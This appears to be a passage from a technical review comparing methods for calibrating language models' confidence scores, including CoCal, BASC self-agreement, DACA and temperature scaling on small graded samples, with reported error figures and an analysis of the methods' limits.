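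*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Its method, CoCal, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a small companion network that takes the model's hidden states as input. Reinforcement learning on maths problems produces many automatically graded answers. CoCal saves the hidden states and grades from every stage of this training, then trains the companion on them in order. The early stages contain many errors that the finished model rarely makes. The post-hoc calibrator in the comparison was the same network, trained on an equal number of new answers from the finished model.

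With Qwen3-8B, the companion had an average ECE of 0.104 on five sets of factual questions, compared with 0.176 for the post-hoc calibrator. The gap was smaller on maths, at 0.103 against 0.120. On SQuAD, the model got 32 per cent of the questions right, and average confidence was close to that for both the companion (35 per cent) and the post-hoc calibrator (34 per cent). But the companion's ECE was 0.037 and the post-hoc calibrator's was 0.143, because the post-hoc calibrator was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in its average confidence.

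These figures are for the version of CoCal that sets the target to 0 for a wrong answer and to the model's success rate on that question for a right answer. If the model succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the average target is 0.75², or 0.56, so the companion learns to be underconfident. That probably helped on factual questions, where accuracy was only 31 per cent. It may also explain part of CoCal's lead over two methods that train the model to state its confidence (0.354 and 0.483), but it can't explain the lead over the post-hoc calibrator, which had the same targets. CoCal needs access to hidden states, and only someone who runs the reinforcement learning can collect its training data. Ni and colleagues tested it on two sizes of one model family.

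### Calibrating on the model's agreement with itself

A running service accumulates prompts at no cost. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, propose BASC, a method that uses these prompts by substituting agreement between two answers for the missing grade. The model answers each logged prompt twice, and the developer records B = 1 if the answers agree and B = 0 if they don't.

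One such pair is weak evidence about one question, but the average over many pairs is informative. Let U be the confidence score of the first answer and S the chance that a new answer to the same prompt would agree with it. Then

E[B | U] = E[S | U].

BASC uses isotonic regression to map each score to the rate at which the model's first and second answers match. For example, if 120 of 200 answers with scores near 0.9 match their second answers, the calibrator should map 0.9 to 0.60. In deployment the model answers each question only once, so the method takes much less compute than sampling many answers to every question. The score can be the average token probability or the output of a probe that the developer trains on other agreement pairs.

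Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two maths datasets and six of them on three sets of factual and science questions. They fitted BASC on unlabelled prompts from either the test dataset or another dataset of the same kind. The average ECEs were:

| Confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
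| Token probability, uncalibrated | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC on a probe | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

BASC more than halved the error when it used prompts from the test dataset. With prompts from another maths dataset, the version based on token probabilities was worse than no calibration, so the relation between token probability and agreement must differ between the two datasets. The probe did better with those prompts. It also did best on maths problems in eight languages, with some languages used for fitting and others for testing. Its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.081 for BASC on token probabilities and 0.135 for uncalibrated token probabilities.

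BASC's guarantee does not cover these transfers, because it assumes that the n prompts used for fitting come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Under that assumption, the calibration error relative to self-agreement shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) · √(log n), up to a constant. Halving this bound takes more than 64 times as many prompts.

In one way, the results for other datasets understate how well BASC would work in real use. A developer who logs prompts can refit BASC on recent traffic, and after a model upgrade can have the new model answer the same prompts twice. The results for the same dataset are then a better guide to real use, although benchmark questions only approximate what users ask.

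### Calibrating against the pre-trained model

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The pre-trained model is often well calibrated, but the further training tends to make it overconfident. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the final model's probabilities on unlabelled questions as close as possible to the pre-trained model's.

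Matching the two models' confidence on every question makes the final model underconfident. Suppose the pre-trained model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.1, but the final model correctly chooses B. The pre-trained model's 0.1 is a poor estimate of the final model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues prove that if a question has k options and the pre-trained model gives the final model's choice a probability below 1/k, the best temperature for that question alone is infinite. Their method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same option.

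On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with grades reached 0.097, but it was fitted on only a small graded set for each subject. The reference can also be a different model, as when using the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

There is less evidence for free-form answers. Luo and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer to a TruthfulQA question was correct and calibrated the probability of "yes", which reduces the task to a choice between two options. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.310 to 0.052. In work on reasoning models, Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from pre-trained models was poorly calibrated.

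### How consistent errors mislead these methods

BASC calibrates agreement, and a user cares about correctness. Write C for BASC's output. By the triangle inequality,

|P(correct | C) − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |P(correct | C) − E[S | C]|.

More prompts shrink the first term on the right. They have no effect on the second, the difference between accuracy and agreement.

Suppose 100 questions have the same score. The model always gives the right answer to 60 of them. On another 30 it has a misconception, such as that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, and always gives the same wrong answer. On the last 10 it guesses and rarely repeats an answer. Agreement is about 0.90 and accuracy about 0.60, so BASC outputs 0.90. If users move to subjects the model knows less well, it might be right on 30 questions and have a misconception on 60. Accuracy would halve but agreement would stay at about 0.90, so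 refitting BASC on the new prompts would not change its output.

Misconceptions of this kind are common on some benchmarks, such as SimpleQA, where Claude's answers to the same question agreed with each other far more often than they were right. On questions with several right answers, agreement instead understates accuracy.

Calibration against the pre-trained model has a similar weakness. Both models learned from much the same text, so they can share a misconception, and DACA keeps the questions on which they agree. The method depends on the pre-trained model being less confident in the wrong answers they share than in the correct ones. Afrin and Shihab's proof that ungraded data can't guarantee calibration applies to both methods. Each assumes that agreement or the pre-trained model's confidence relates to correctness in a particular way, and testing that assumption requires graded answers.

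### Sixteen grades from the target

The most direct remedy is to grade some deployment answers and refit. Afrin and Shihab did this with 16 graded answers from each target benchmark. These are their results for temperature scaling, relative to the judges' raw scores:

| Temperature fitted on | Graded answers | Change in Brier score | Harmful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One other benchmark | 24 | −0.147 | 13% |
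| Seven other benchmarks, pooled | 168 | −0.163 | 17% |
| The target benchmark | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

Calibrating on 16 answers from the target distribution worked slightly better than calibrating on 168 pooled from other distributions, and it caused harm less often. It improved on pooling by only 0.008, and its Brier score of 0.243 is barely below the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The scores being calibrated separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, which limits how much a calibrator can help.

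With so few grades, each additional parameter noticeably increases the expected error. As a rule of thumb from large-sample theory, each parameter fitted to n grades adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, the penalty that fitting usually minimises. With 16 grades, that is 0.03 for temperature scaling, which has one parameter, and 0.06 for Platt scaling, which has two. With 500 grades, the increases are only 0.001 and 0.002, so the choice should depend on which formula fits better.

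The floor of one half also makes temperature scaling safer than Platt scaling when the sample happens to contain mostly wrong answers. Both methods are at risk when the sample happens to contain too many right answers. If the true accuracy is 0.9, all 16 answers are correct 19 per cent of the time. When that happens and every score is above 0.5, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. A developer can prevent this by setting a lower limit for the temperature.

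The same floor makes calibration worse when the model is usually wrong. Suppose every answer scores 0.9 but only 30 per cent are correct. Temperature scaling then leaves a squared calibration error of at least 0.04, however many answers the developer grades. Using the share of correct answers among n graded answers as the confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which is below 0.04 when n is at least six. It then makes sense to keep the slope in Platt scaling fixed and refit only the shift b, which is still a single parameter.

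Grading 16 answers is easy on a benchmark, where a program compares each answer with a reference. Deployment questions have no reference, so someone has to find the right answer. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 16 answers take 80 minutes and 500 take about 42 hours. A long report may contain dozens of claims to check, but grading them provides much less information than grading the same number of independent claims.

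A language model judge can grade the answers for much less, but its errors carry over into the calibrator. If the true accuracy is 0.80 and the judge marks 10 per cent of right answers wrong and 10 per cent of wrong answers right, the measured accuracy is 0.74. A calibrator fitted to those grades will give confidence scores that are about 0.06 too low on average, and grading more answers with the same judge won't reduce that error. If an expert regrades some of the answers, the developer can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the measured accuracy.

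The graded answers should be a random sample of current traffic, because grading only answers that users complained about would make the model look less accurate than it is. Developers can also use a random sample to test a calibrator fitted without labels, by comparing its average confidence with the share of correct answers. With 16 graded answers and an accuracy near one half, the standard error of that share is 0.125, so only a gap of about 0.25 or more would be distinguishable from chance. With 100 graded answers, a gap of about 0.10 would be enough.
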